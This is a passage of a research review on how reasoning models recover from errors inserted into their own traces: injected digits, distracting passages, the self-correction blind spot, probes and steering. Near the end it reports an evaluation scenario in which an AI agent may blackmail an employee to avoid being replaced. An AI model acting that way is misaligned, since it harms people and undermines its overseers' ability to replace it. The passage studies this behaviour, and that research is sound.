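A summary from another attempt can contain the answer, so recovering after reading one isn't the same as self-correction. In one published example, a model has gone wrong on a geometry problem when it receives a summary of another attempt that gives the answer as 480. The model compares this with its own work and adopts it. When it continues from the same beginning without the summary, it reaches a wrong answer of 80.

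In a harder test, where every attempt began with the first 30% of a failed solution, the exchange still raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 28.75% to 41.88%. Some attempts presumably recovered by themselves and passed on what they had found. When QwQ-32B worked on AIME problems, summaries shared after 8,000 tokens changed the direction of 18% of attempts, compared with only 6% after 24,000 tokens.

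A good beginning doesn't guarantee success either. When the 14-billion-parameter model started from the first 15% of its correct solutions, it was right 74.38% of the time without the exchange and 87.50% with it. A poor opening lowers the chance of success, but models also make many mistakes later.

### Thinking traps and restarts

In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to find exactly where an attempt goes wrong. They define a thinking trap as the earliest passage that commits the model to a serious error, such as a false assumption or an unjustified leap, and so restricts everything that follows. Small arithmetic slips don't count. In one geometry example, the model assumes that a polygon's corners lie on a circle and builds the rest of its solution on that assumption.

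Another language model, GLM-4.7, searched for traps in traces from four models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. It found them in 89% of 484 failed attempts. The rate ranged from 93% for the smallest model to 80% for the largest. Two people checked 100 of its judgments and agreed with 93% of them.

The 89% figure is the share of failed attempts in which the judge, which had the correct answer, could identify an early error. It doesn't measure how often such an error leads to failure, which would require counting the attempts that contained a trap and still succeeded. The researchers found 406 traces in which the judge flagged an uncorrected trap but the final answer was right. They removed these from their training data as inconsistent, although in some of them the model may have recovered without showing the correction in the trace.

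Their resampling experiment is more informative about recovery. It compares three ways of continuing a trapped attempt: cutting the trace at the trap and restarting from there, keeping the trap and continuing from a later passage in which the model checks or questions its work, and continuing from a random point. The table shows how often the continuations were correct.

| Model | Restart at the trap | Continue from a later self-check | Continue from a random point |
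|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Restarting without the error that the judge marked more than doubled the 20-billion-parameter model's success rate compared with continuing from a self-check. This is good evidence that the error does harm, because the model and the problems are the same. But more than four in five restarts still failed. The problems were hard for the models, and most of the failures would probably have happened without that error.

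The traps were concentrated near the beginning of the trace, with 44% in the first fifth. Models have more time to detect an early error, and they escaped from these early traps in about 16 to 20% of continuations, compared with 10 to 11% for traps in the last fifth.

Chen and colleagues used these findings to build a tool that predicts where a trace went wrong, estimates the model's chance of escaping the error, and restarts the model if that chance is low. Averaged over five benchmarks, the tool raised accuracy from 48.9% to 50.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 64.5% to 69.1% for the 8-billion one, and from 67.0% to 68.5% for the 20-billion one. These gains required 31% more tokens in total. For the 120-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 79.2%. The researchers suggest that a strong model's trace is often nearly right, so a badly placed restart discards useful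 work.

### Altered final digits

In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) changed much less of the trace. They took a correct trace by DeepSeek-R1, altered one or more digits in its stated result, and left the working intact. Then they gave a model the question and the altered trace, which they introduced with the words "Below is your previous thought".

In one example, the task is to multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991. The correct result is 159,973,388,714,262, but the altered trace gives 159,973,389,714,262, which is a million too high. DeepSeek-R1 worked through the multiplication again and got every step right until the last addition, 159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082, where it repeated the altered result instead of giving the correct sum.

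On word problems with a single altered digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao always adopted the false result. OpenAI's o1 did so about a third of the time, and o3-mini never did. Warnings had mixed effects. When the prompt said that the earlier thought was wrong and should be ignored, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao still adopted every false result, and o3-mini began to adopt about half of them.

That last result is probably noise, because the study uses only six word problems. DeepSeek-R1 stopped without answering three of them. The experiment shows that such failures happen, but it can't give a reliable rate.

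Changes in reasoning time help explain the failures. On the three word problems it completed, DeepSeek-R1 originally reasoned for 74 to 150 seconds, but it took only 14 to 18 seconds when given the altered trace. The more resistant o3-mini took longer than before. The supplied result seems to have led DeepSeek-R1 to check less. In the arithmetic problems, models generally resisted better when more digits were wrong, perhaps because the discrepancy was easier to see.

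The altered trace was in the user's message, not in the model's own turn, so this is not a prefill experiment. Tsui found that models correct errors more readily in a user's message than in their own turn. If that applies here, a prefilled version could be even more damaging, but Cui and colleagues' results don't show whether it would be.

### An off-topic passage in the traces of 15 models

The claim that recovery is unrelated to benchmark scores rests mainly on Li and Goyal's comparison of 15 open-weight models. For each model, they used 200 of its own traces and 50 distracting passages, each taken from the first 20% of a trace the model wrote for another question. They joined a passage to the interrupted trace with a new line and the words "Wait. Let me think", a phrase that models often use when they change direction.

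The table shows how often the models still answered the original question correctly, averaged over five insertion points. All 15 models had solved each of the mathematics questions in eight out of eight attempts. The benchmark score is an average over five sets of mathematics problems. Li and Goyal report no coding result for LIMO-32B.

| Model | Mathematics benchmarks | Recovery, mathematics | Recovery, coding |
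|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6% | 40.6% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 54.1 | 81.4% | 56.1% |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 54.8 | 88.0% | 74.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.3 | 82.4% | 65.1% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2 | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4% | 77.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 64.6 | 73.5% | 54.5% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3% | – |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 72.1 | 85.6% | 74.9% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8% | 40.7% |
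| Qwen3-8B | 79.1 | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 81.1 | 87.8% | 59.6% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4% | 43.0% |
| **Average** | **67.4** | **74.9%** | **59.1%** |

The mathematics scores and recovery rates in this table have a correlation of −0.20. Without the two models that recover worst, LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B, the correlation is almost exactly zero. In coding, the correlation is −0.39, which is too weak to mean much with 14 models, several of them closely related. It is therefore fair to call recovery unrelated to benchmark scores, but the data don't support the stronger claim that higher-scoring models are generally more fragile.

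There are signs that larger models within a family recover less often. In mathematics, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters recover 98.4%, 85.9% and 71.8% of the time, respectively. Yang and colleagues found a similar decline with short irrelevant thoughts. But Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has almost as many parameters as the 32-billion-parameter model, recovers 87.8% of the time.

A small training set can't explain the poor recovery of both of the weakest models. LIMO-32B was trained to reason on only 817 examples, but AM-Thinking-32B was trained on 2.84 million and then went through RL. In further experiments, Li and Goyal found that student models of AM-Thinking-32B also recovered poorly, and that RL then improved them considerably.

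A model's ability on the particular question does affect recovery. In a second set of questions, chosen separately for each model, Li and Goyal included some that the model had solved only once in eight attempts. Qwen3-1.7B recovered on 41% of those and on 91% of the ones it had always solved. The 41% is still well above one in eight, probably because the interrupted traces came from successful attempts, so the model often had part of a correct solution to return to.

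Two checks suggest that the details of the passage don't matter much. Passages from other models gave similar results, and scores changed by more than five points for only one of the 15 models. Doubling the passage's length lowered average recovery by about four points at the same insertion points, on the questions chosen separately for each model. The passage's position matters more, and most models do worst when it comes at the start, before they have restated the question.

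The inserted passage is irrelevant to the task but may contain good reasoning about a different question, so the test measures whether a model returns to its task, not whether it can find an error. A model can do poorly at the first and well at the second. EXAONE-Deep-32B, which often followed unrelated openings in von Recum and colleagues' study, recovered from almost every early wrong step.

The linking phrase could also contribute to the low recovery rates. "Wait. Let me think" reads as the model's own decision to drop its earlier line of thought, and the passage that follows appears to be the new one. An agent that receives an irrelevant document from a search tool would normally see it labelled as a search result, so the low recovery rates may not carry over there.

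### Whether correct guidance helps

Li and Goyal also ran the opposite test, in which the inserted reasoning is correct. They chose mathematics questions that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts and started its trace with the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a correct solution by a stronger model (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B). They left out five of the 15 models because those models had failed too few questions.

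On questions that all ten remaining models found this hard, none succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. Even with 80% of a correct solution in its trace, the best model finished only 14.2% of its attempts correctly. Guidance from a model's own teacher was no better. Qwen3-1.7B, which was trained partly by Qwen3-235B, did worse with that model's guidance than with guidance from the other two guiding models.

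Success rates were higher, at 20 to 35%, on questions chosen separately for each model, but these rates are inflated. Models often reach an answer early and spend the rest of the trace checking it, so a partial solution may already contain the final answer. On average, 18.6% of the guiding passages contained it, and the success rate was 26.7%. Some of the remaining successes would have happened anyway, because the set includes questions that a model sometimes solves without help.

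Models also failed to use answers they had been given. When given 80% of the guide's solution, R1-Qwen-1.5B was right 43.0% of the time, although 46.2% of those partial solutions contained the answer. Li and Goyal report that models often reject a correct answer in the guidance and follow a wrong line of reasoning instead.

Coding results look better, with success rates of 36 to 56% for individually chosen questions. To see how much the models' own reasoning contributed, the researchers ended the reasoning trace right after the guidance and made the models answer immediately. DeepScaleR-1.5B then succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 37.3% when it could reason further. When given 80% of the solution, R1-Qwen-1.5B did better without further reasoning (66.0%) than with it (60.8%).

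Unfamiliar text can't be the whole explanation. On questions that the models could always solve, guidance from another model left success rates at 98 to 100%, including 98.1% for AM-Thinking-32B. This result also serves as a control for the distraction test, since it shows that a long passage by another model does little or no harm on an easy problem if it stays on topic. Unfamiliar text could still have a smaller effect on hard problems that this test would miss, because the models can solve the easy ones with or without the guidance.

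*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about guidance. In its experiments, models that continued from part of another model's trace often did better than models that had to answer from it immediately, which suggests that they can build on unfinished reasoning. The benefit depended on the task and on the model's own competence. Li and Goyal chose questions on which models were least competent, so their results show how little guidance helps when a question is too hard for the model.

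## The view that models can correct mistakes but often do not start to

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it, or because nothing prompts it to check. This view holds that the second is often the cause, and that adding as little as one word can get the model to use an ability it already has. The main evidence is Tsui's Self-Correction Bench, published in July 2025 and since revised, which mostly concerns models without reasoning training.

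### The same error in two places

To separate a missing trigger from a lack of knowledge, Tsui tests each model on the same error in two arrangements, in the user's message (an external error) and in the model's own turn (an internal error). The self-correction blind spot is the share of its external accuracy that the model loses when the error is internal:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{internal accuracy}}{\text{external accuracy}}$$

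Accuracy here means the share of responses that reach the correct final answer. A blind spot of 0 means that the placement makes no difference, and 1 means that the model never recovers from errors in its own turn. (If external accuracy is zero, Tsui sets the blind spot to zero.) Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 show how the formula works:

| Model and errors | External accuracy | Internal accuracy | Blind spot |
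|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, trivial errors | 0.906 | 0.462 | 1 − 0.462/0.906 = 0.49 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, school mathematics | 0.889 | 0.916 | 1 − 0.916/0.889 ≈ −0.03 |

The smaller model loses about half of its accuracy. The larger one does slightly better when the error is in its own turn, so its blind spot is negative.

The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be high even when a model can rarely fix the error. On the hardest of Tsui's three datasets, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a blind spot of 0.89, but it corrects only 18% of external errors and 2% of internal ones. Its blind spot in school mathematics is similar, at 0.97, but the gap between the two correction rates is 63 percentage points.

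### Results for 14 models

The easiest dataset has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as C for the letter that comes after A. The next has 1,313 school mathematics problems in which GPT-4.1 inserted an error. The hardest has 448 solutions with errors that language models made unprompted, though not necessarily the models under test. One problem is to count the ways to seat five Democrats, five Republicans and an Independent around a table with each party sitting together. The wrong solution uses 60 orders for each party of five instead of 120, so the answer is 7,200 instead of 28,800.

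The 14 models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%. The table shows their average accuracy, including in tests where Tsui added one word after the internal error.

| Placement of the error | Trivial | School mathematics | Models' wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's turn, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
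| Model's turn, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Model's turn, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Models differ widely in how often they correct errors placed in their own turn. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of trivial errors there, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B corrected 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of two closed models Tsui tested separately, corrected 99.7% of trivial errors in a user's message but only 42.7% in its own turn. This gap between user and model turns also appears outside mathematics. In puzzles about people swapping objects, Qwen3-14B corrected 99.6% of errors in the user's message and 9.6% of those in its own turn.

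The two arrangements differ both in who seems to have made the error and in whether the model has to write more. A user's message calls for a reply, but when the model's own turn already contains a complete answer, as in the trivial questions, the model can stop. Some of the blind spot may therefore be a tendency to end the turn once there is an answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the turn, and so makes no claim about whether models recognise text as their own. The models in von Recum and colleagues' study had less opportunity to stop because they were in the middle of a reasoning trace.

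### What "Wait" adds

Adding "Wait" after the internal error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without further training. Tsui chose the word because reasoning models often produce it on their own. After an internal error in school mathematics, QwQ-32B began its continuation with "Wait" 73% of the time.

Any added word stops the model from ending its turn immediately, which could explain some of the improvement. The choice of word evidently matters too, since "However" and "But" help much less than "Wait" in school mathematics.

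The most convincing evidence for an unused ability comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Both modes use the same weights, and only the formatting of the conversation determines which mode the model uses. Averaged over the three datasets, Qwen3-32B's accuracy after an internal error was 4.5% without thinking, 79.3% without thinking but with "Wait", and 89.4% with thinking. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 11.7%, 86.8% and 84.3%. Because the weights are the same, a lack of ability can't explain the low accuracy without thinking.

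### Correction words in training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that models learn from after pretraining. Developers usually choose polished answers, which don't show anyone making a mistake and correcting it. Tsui counted correction words, including "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", in several public training sets. In five sets for ordinary assistants, the median example contained none and the 95th percentile was one. In two large sets of reasoning traces, Mixture-of-Thoughts and OpenThoughts3, the medians were 30 and 170.

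Because these counts are per example and reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, they exaggerate the difference in how often the words occur in a given length of text. "But" and "However" also have many uses besides correction. Still, a model whose training data contains hardly any corrections in the middle of an answer has had little chance to learn when to make one.

To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 short traces from Mixture-of-Thoughts using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. More than 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, so the model is very unlikely to have improved by learning mathematics from them. The blind spot fell by 76.0% overall.

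| Errors | External accuracy, before → after | Internal accuracy, before → after | Blind spot, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 79.7% → 67.8% | 13.6% → 61.9% | 0.83 → 0.09 |
| School mathematics | 65.2% → 55.6% | 1.9% → 36.3% | 0.97 → 0.35 |
| Models' wrong solutions | 18.1% → 29.5% | 2.0% → 23.2% | 0.89 → 0.21 |

Most importantly, internal accuracy rose sharply on all three datasets. But the 76.0% figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because the model also became worse at correcting external errors on two of the datasets. If its external accuracy on trivial errors had stayed at 79.7%, the blind spot for those errors would have been 0.22 instead of 0.09.

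### The conversational-role direction

Tsui also looked for the blind spot inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each token, every layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error in both arrangements and averaged the difference:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{internal}} - h_i^{\text{external}}\right)$$

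Here *h* is the activations on one example and *N* is the number of examples. Tsui calls *d* the conversational-role direction. The direction was similar on all three datasets, so it doesn't depend on the particular errors.

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Tsui subtracted a multiple of it from the activations while the model processed an internal error. This steering moves the model towards the state it would be in if a user had made the error. At three times the direction's length, Llama's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random direction of the same length left it at 1.9%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to zero. Qwen needed stronger steering, and its accuracy rose from 19.0% to 60.8% at five times the length. At that strength, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before its correction, as if replying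 to a user.

This is good causal evidence that the representation of conversational role affects correction, at least in these two small models. It doesn't account for the whole blind spot, since even at the strongest setting, steering closed only about half the gap between Llama's internal and external accuracy in school mathematics.

Adding "Wait" seems to work differently from steering. Tsui found that it shifts the activations along the same direction by an average of only 0.09 times the direction's length in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen. Steering by the full length had little effect on Llama's school mathematics, so shifts this small can't explain the large improvement from "Wait". Tsui suggests that models learned in pretraining to expect a re-examination after words like "Wait", but has not tested this. The measurement also covers only one layer, so the two effects could still converge in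 later layers.

### Changing the label on a false claim

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, also found that the apparent source of a false claim affects how often an agent explicitly rejects it. They put a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into an agent's earlier reasoning and told the agent to audit its work. In some conditions they also repeated the step, character for character, as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory.

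With the most effective label, this rate rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in ten of twelve combinations of model and task. Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the false step in logic puzzles when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it in 93% of cases when a user's message repeated it. Adding "Wait" before the repeated claim gave no clear further gain. Here "Wait" was part of a user's message, so the result doesn't contradict Tsui's.

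The relabelled conditions showed the claim twice and the baseline only once, and repeating a claim draws attention to it, whoever appears to be speaking. Chen, Su and colleagues checked this partly by setting the claim apart with brackets or tags that named no speaker. In Qwen2.5-72B, this separation explained some of the gain, and the role label explained the rest. Each combination had only 30 cases, so the individual rates are uncertain.

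The study also differs from Tsui's in what it counts as success. Tsui counts a model as successful if it reaches the right answer without mentioning the error, but Chen, Su and colleagues do not, and they report that such silent corrections were common. Relabelling mainly made models point out the error more often and did not improve their final answers.

### A mathematical account of the blind spot

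Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot from how errors spread through a model's internal state. They write *hₜ* for the state after token *t* and ask how a small disturbance of one state changes the next. A matrix *Jₜ*, made up of the partial derivatives of *hₜ* with respect to *hₜ₋₁*, describes this change, and the product of these matrices describes the effect over *T* tokens:

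$$F_T = J_1 J_2 \cdots J_T$$

The theory depends on the spectral radius ρ of this product, which is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If ρ is above 1, some disturbances grow when the product is applied repeatedly, and if ρ is below 1, all of them eventually die out. In one dimension, for example, a disturbance that grows by 1% per token is 2.7 times as large after 100 tokens, while one that shrinks by 1% per token falls to 0.37 times its original size. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the model's own error then grows until its predictions agree with the error.

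They make three assumptions for this result:

- There is a limit on how much any single step can magnify a disturbance.
- Each state equals the previous state plus a smooth function of that state and the earlier tokens.
- No two eigenvalues tie for the largest.

A fourth assumption limits the size of updates in RL and matters only for a separate theorem about training.

The assumption about successive states doesn't fit transformers, the type of network that nearly all language models use. In a transformer, this kind of addition links one layer to the next at the same token, not one token to the next. The theory also treats an internal error as a disturbance of the state and an external error as text in the prompt. In Tsui's experiment both are text that the experimenter typed, so the difference the theory relies on isn't present.

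Its explanation of "Wait" has a further problem. Petrova and Vejsiu define a word's strength κ as the size of the change it makes to the state, relative to that change plus the size of the state itself. They claim that a word triggers correction exactly when

$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

When ρ is 1 or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any word that affects the state would pass. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold "vacuous" in this range, but their theory places the blind spot in the same range. They explain the success of "Wait" with ρ = 0.95, a value at which their theory predicts no blind spot. In their proof, they also derive that κ must be below the threshold and then conclude that it must be above it.

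The blind spot is well documented, but this theory doesn't explain it, and the reported measurements don't change that. Petrova and Vejsiu's main results give an average blind spot of 64.5% without intervention, but that is Tsui's figure for 14 other models. The four text models that Petrova and Vejsiu measured average about 36%, with blind spots of 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%.

### Errors the models made themselves

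Tsui's main test uses errors that models mostly know how to correct, and natural errors may be different. Tsui therefore also collected errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made on mathematics and factual questions. The models had left these errors uncorrected, so the models' internal accuracy on them is zero by definition and the formula is uninformative. Tsui can still measure how often a model corrects its own error when that error appears in a user's message.

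The models did so for only 4.3 to 10.8% of the errors, depending on the model and the dataset. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of natural errors that a model could have caught. The other errors are ambiguous, because a model may fail to correct an external error even when it has the knowledge needed. Tsui also says the 64.5% figure describes the controlled test and isn't an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in normal use.

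The lower bound is also somewhat uncertain. When a model replies to a user, it attempts the question again, and a model that sometimes gets the question right may do so this time without recognising its error. The samples are also small, with 76 to 274 errors each. The estimate from one sample is 5.3%, with a margin of error of 5.1 percentage points.

These results support the view more strongly for some errors than for others. In the main test, the 14 models corrected 88% of external errors in school mathematics, so a missing trigger explains most of their failures to correct internal ones. Among small models' natural errors, a missing trigger can be shown to explain at most about one in ten, and a lack of knowledge could explain most of the rest.

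### Signals of error inside the model

If models often fail to act on the information they have, their activations might show that something is wrong even when their text doesn't. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the activations whether a mathematics trace would end in a wrong answer. They measured success by the probability that a probe gives a random wrong trace a higher error score than a random correct one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

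For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 0.95 on new problems, while the model's stated confidence scored 0.67. The model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones. After only the first step of a trace, a probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used only the words of that step.

Other models gave weaker results. Yuan and colleagues tested probes on new problems for five models, and the scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.96. Because a probe may just be detecting that a problem is hard, they also compared right and wrong traces for the same problem. In several models, the wrong traces got higher error scores. For the one reasoning model in the study, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, only 14 problems allowed this comparison, and the right traces scored slightly higher. The evidence that models internally represent their errors is therefore weakest for reasoning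 models.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve two models' answers.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steer activations away from the error direction | −6 to +3 points | 0 to +4 points |
| Pick the best of 12 attempts with the probe | 62% correct (majority vote: 75%) | 70% correct (majority vote: 75%) |
| Ask for a revision of every answer | −3 points | −3 points |
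| Ask for a revision of wrong answers only | +1 point | +1 point |
| Mix in activations from a correct trace, half and half | 65% → 0% correct | 33% → 7% correct |

The revision test is the most relevant to triggering. The researchers used the known answers to ask for a revision only when the model was wrong, which is a perfect trigger. The 3-billion-parameter model got 40% of its answers wrong and gained one point from revision, so it fixed about one wrong answer in 40. Telling these small models to try again was rarely enough, which agrees with Tsui's low figures for natural errors.

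Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it reflects the quality of the reasoning but can't change it. The last experiment in the table is weak evidence for this, because activations from another trace contain much more than an error signal, and mixing them in made the output incoherent. In the same experiment, subtracting only the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. These percentages would fit a set of only 15 problems, where the gain would be two more correct answers, so the result proves little either way.

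A different experiment shows that an internal signal can cause a model to detect an error. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then judge its own answers. It accepted 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Activations at the line break just after an answer were better than the model's stated confidence at predicting which wrong answers it would reject. When the researchers removed the information about the answer from the model's input, it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the normal activations at that one line break brought back about 74% of that ability.

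Detecting an error still didn't guarantee that the model could correct it. When the model changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time. The signal predicted these successes only weakly, with a score of 0.61. Trivia answers involve no reasoning trace, so Kumaran and colleagues can only suggest that reasoning models have learned to use the same signal to recheck their work.

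### Raising and lowering doubt

Reasoning models readily express doubt after an insertion, so their training must have given them some kind of trigger for it. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this trigger in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* by comparing Llama-3.1-8B with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reasoning model DeepSeek made from it. They found a direction in the original model's activations that made the reasoning model backtrack, or drop its current approach and try another. The same direction didn't make the original model backtrack at any strength they tried, so training apparently connected an existing representation to a new behaviour.

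The direction is only part of the mechanism, since it was often active when the model didn't backtrack. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found a small set of internal features just before "wait" that make the word more or less likely, as reported in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*. Different features led to different behaviour afterwards, including starting again, recalling a fact and double-checking. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the general idea that pretrained models already have the basic reasoning abilities and later training teaches them when to use those abilities.

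Models don't always learn when to backtrack. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* found that beginning a trace with "Okay" or "Alright" made distilled models backtrack more and improved their mathematics scores. By default, the models backtracked on factual questions, where it hurt, and backtracked too little on questions such as 6 + 3 in base 7, where it would have helped. Whether they backtracked depended more on superficial wording than on the structure of the problem.

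Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, triggered doubt in Qwen3-1.7B using a pair of models, one that describes an activation in words and another that turns a description back into an activation. At a paragraph break, Vitenko edited the description so that it predicted the sentence "Wait, let me double-check that." Vitenko then rebuilt activations from the edited and original descriptions and applied the difference between them to Qwen3-1.7B as a single small push.

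At ordinary paragraph breaks, this raised the share of continuations whose next paragraph began with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%. A random push of the same size had no such effect. The opposite edit, a prediction that the solution would continue, reduced doubt from 96.5% to 74.2% at points where the model had been about to write "Wait".

Turning these edits into a general control for doubt was harder. Vitenko averaged the doubt edits from 35 places in one trace and applied the result throughout new traces, but doubt didn't increase. At low strength, reversing the averaged "continue" edit raised the number of doubtful paragraphs per trace from 28.7 to 53.2 but didn't improve accuracy. At full strength, accuracy fell by five points and 55% of the outputs reached the length limit.

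The likely reason is that most episodes of doubt occur when the answer is already right or fail to correct a wrong one. In 1,000 undisturbed traces, only 1.8% of doubtful episodes changed the model's answer from wrong to right. In 41%, the answer was already right and stayed right, and in most of the others it stayed wrong. By contrast, Tsui's "Wait" comes immediately after an error that the model can usually correct, which is where a trigger can help most.

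The useful checks are rare but seem to matter on hard problems. When Vitenko used the "continue" direction to suppress doubt, accuracy didn't change on the easiest of five levels of competition mathematics but fell by 8.2 points on the hardest. Suppression may also have done other damage. A probe could predict fairly well when a useful check was about to begin, but turning suppression off at those moments preserved no more accuracy than turning it off at random.

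## The view that the tests measure reactions to foreign text

Experimenters usually insert mistakes that the tested model was unlikely to make. On this view, a recovery rate mainly measures how a model reacts to text it was unlikely to write, and may be weak evidence of how it handles its own errors. Published rates may therefore make models look more or less robust than they are.

### Why unlikely errors may give the wrong recovery rate

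In the egg problem, a model might occasionally write 12 × 7 = 74, but it would almost never write 12 × 7 = 9,000. The second error is much easier to notice. If someone other than the model chooses the errors, the test can easily contain too many obvious ones.

Let π(*e*) be the probability that the model itself writes the error *e* at a given point in its trace, and let *R*(*e*) be its recovery rate after that error. The recovery rate for natural errors weights each error by how often the model makes it. The test instead weights each error by *g*(*e*), its share of the experimenter's insertions:

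$$R_{\text{natural}} = \frac{\sum_e \pi(e)\,R(e)}{\sum_e \pi(e)}, \qquad R_{\text{test}} = \sum_e g(e)\,R(e)$$

The recovery rates for inserted and natural errors are certain to be equal only if the experimenter's errors occur in the same proportions as the model's own, or if the model recovers equally well from all of them. Suppose a model wrongly writes 74 in 1% of its attempts and 9,000 in 0.01%, and recovers from the first error 40% of the time and from the second 95%. Its recovery rate for natural errors is about 41%, but a test that inserts each error equally often gives 67.5%.

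Inserted text can also lower the recovery rate for reasons unrelated to the mistake, such as an unfamiliar style. In von Recum and colleagues' study, even an accurate paraphrase made models fail more often.

Models also tend to make natural errors on problems they find hard, which may be why Tsui's small models rarely corrected their own errors even when those errors appeared in a user's message. Rewording injected errors to match natural ones would not remove this difference, because it comes from the problems on which the errors occur.

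Whether text is off-policy depends on how likely the model is to produce it at that point in the trace, not on who wrote it. A passage that the model wrote for another question, like those in Li and Goyal's distraction test, is therefore still off-policy.

### Resampling a sentence instead of writing one

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared inserted sentences with sentences the model produced itself at the same point. Their basic method was resampling, in which they cut a trace just before a chosen sentence, let the model continue from there 100 times, and examined the distribution of outcomes.

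A model often repeats an idea after someone removes it. If an experimenter deletes "12 × 7 = 84" from the egg trace, the model may simply work it out again in the next sentence, and the deletion will seem to have had no effect. Macar and colleagues therefore measure two things:

- **Resilience** is the number of rounds of resampling needed to get rid of a sentence's content. After each round, a program looks for the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If it is similar enough, the researchers resample again from that sentence.
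- **Effect** is the change in outcomes once the content is gone from the whole trace.

For a sentence *Sᵢ*, they compute the effect as

$$\text{effect}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\big\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

Here *A′* is the outcome after resampling, *Tⱼ* is the new sentence at position *j*, and ≉ means "not similar in meaning to". The last term is the distribution of outcomes with the original sentence in place. *D*ₖₗ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

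They applied this to four open-weight reasoning models in a scenario where an AI agent reads a company's email and may blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. Sentences about the agent's own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds and had an effect of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects.

### Inserted sentences compared with resampled ones

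Macar and colleagues tried to change the agent's decision by inserting sentences that raised a doubt, an ethical concern, a possible consequence or an alternative, or that told the model to pause or question its approach. Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from another model's trace or from the same model's trace in a different context. For the on-policy version, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning.

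The off-policy sentences had small, unstable effects on the decision, mostly close to zero. Resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen points in the trace.

Macar and colleagues also checked how the model reacted right after each insertion. The table shows how often it carried on as if the sentence weren't there, in the blackmail scenario, in a whistleblowing scenario, and on competition mathematics problems.

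| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
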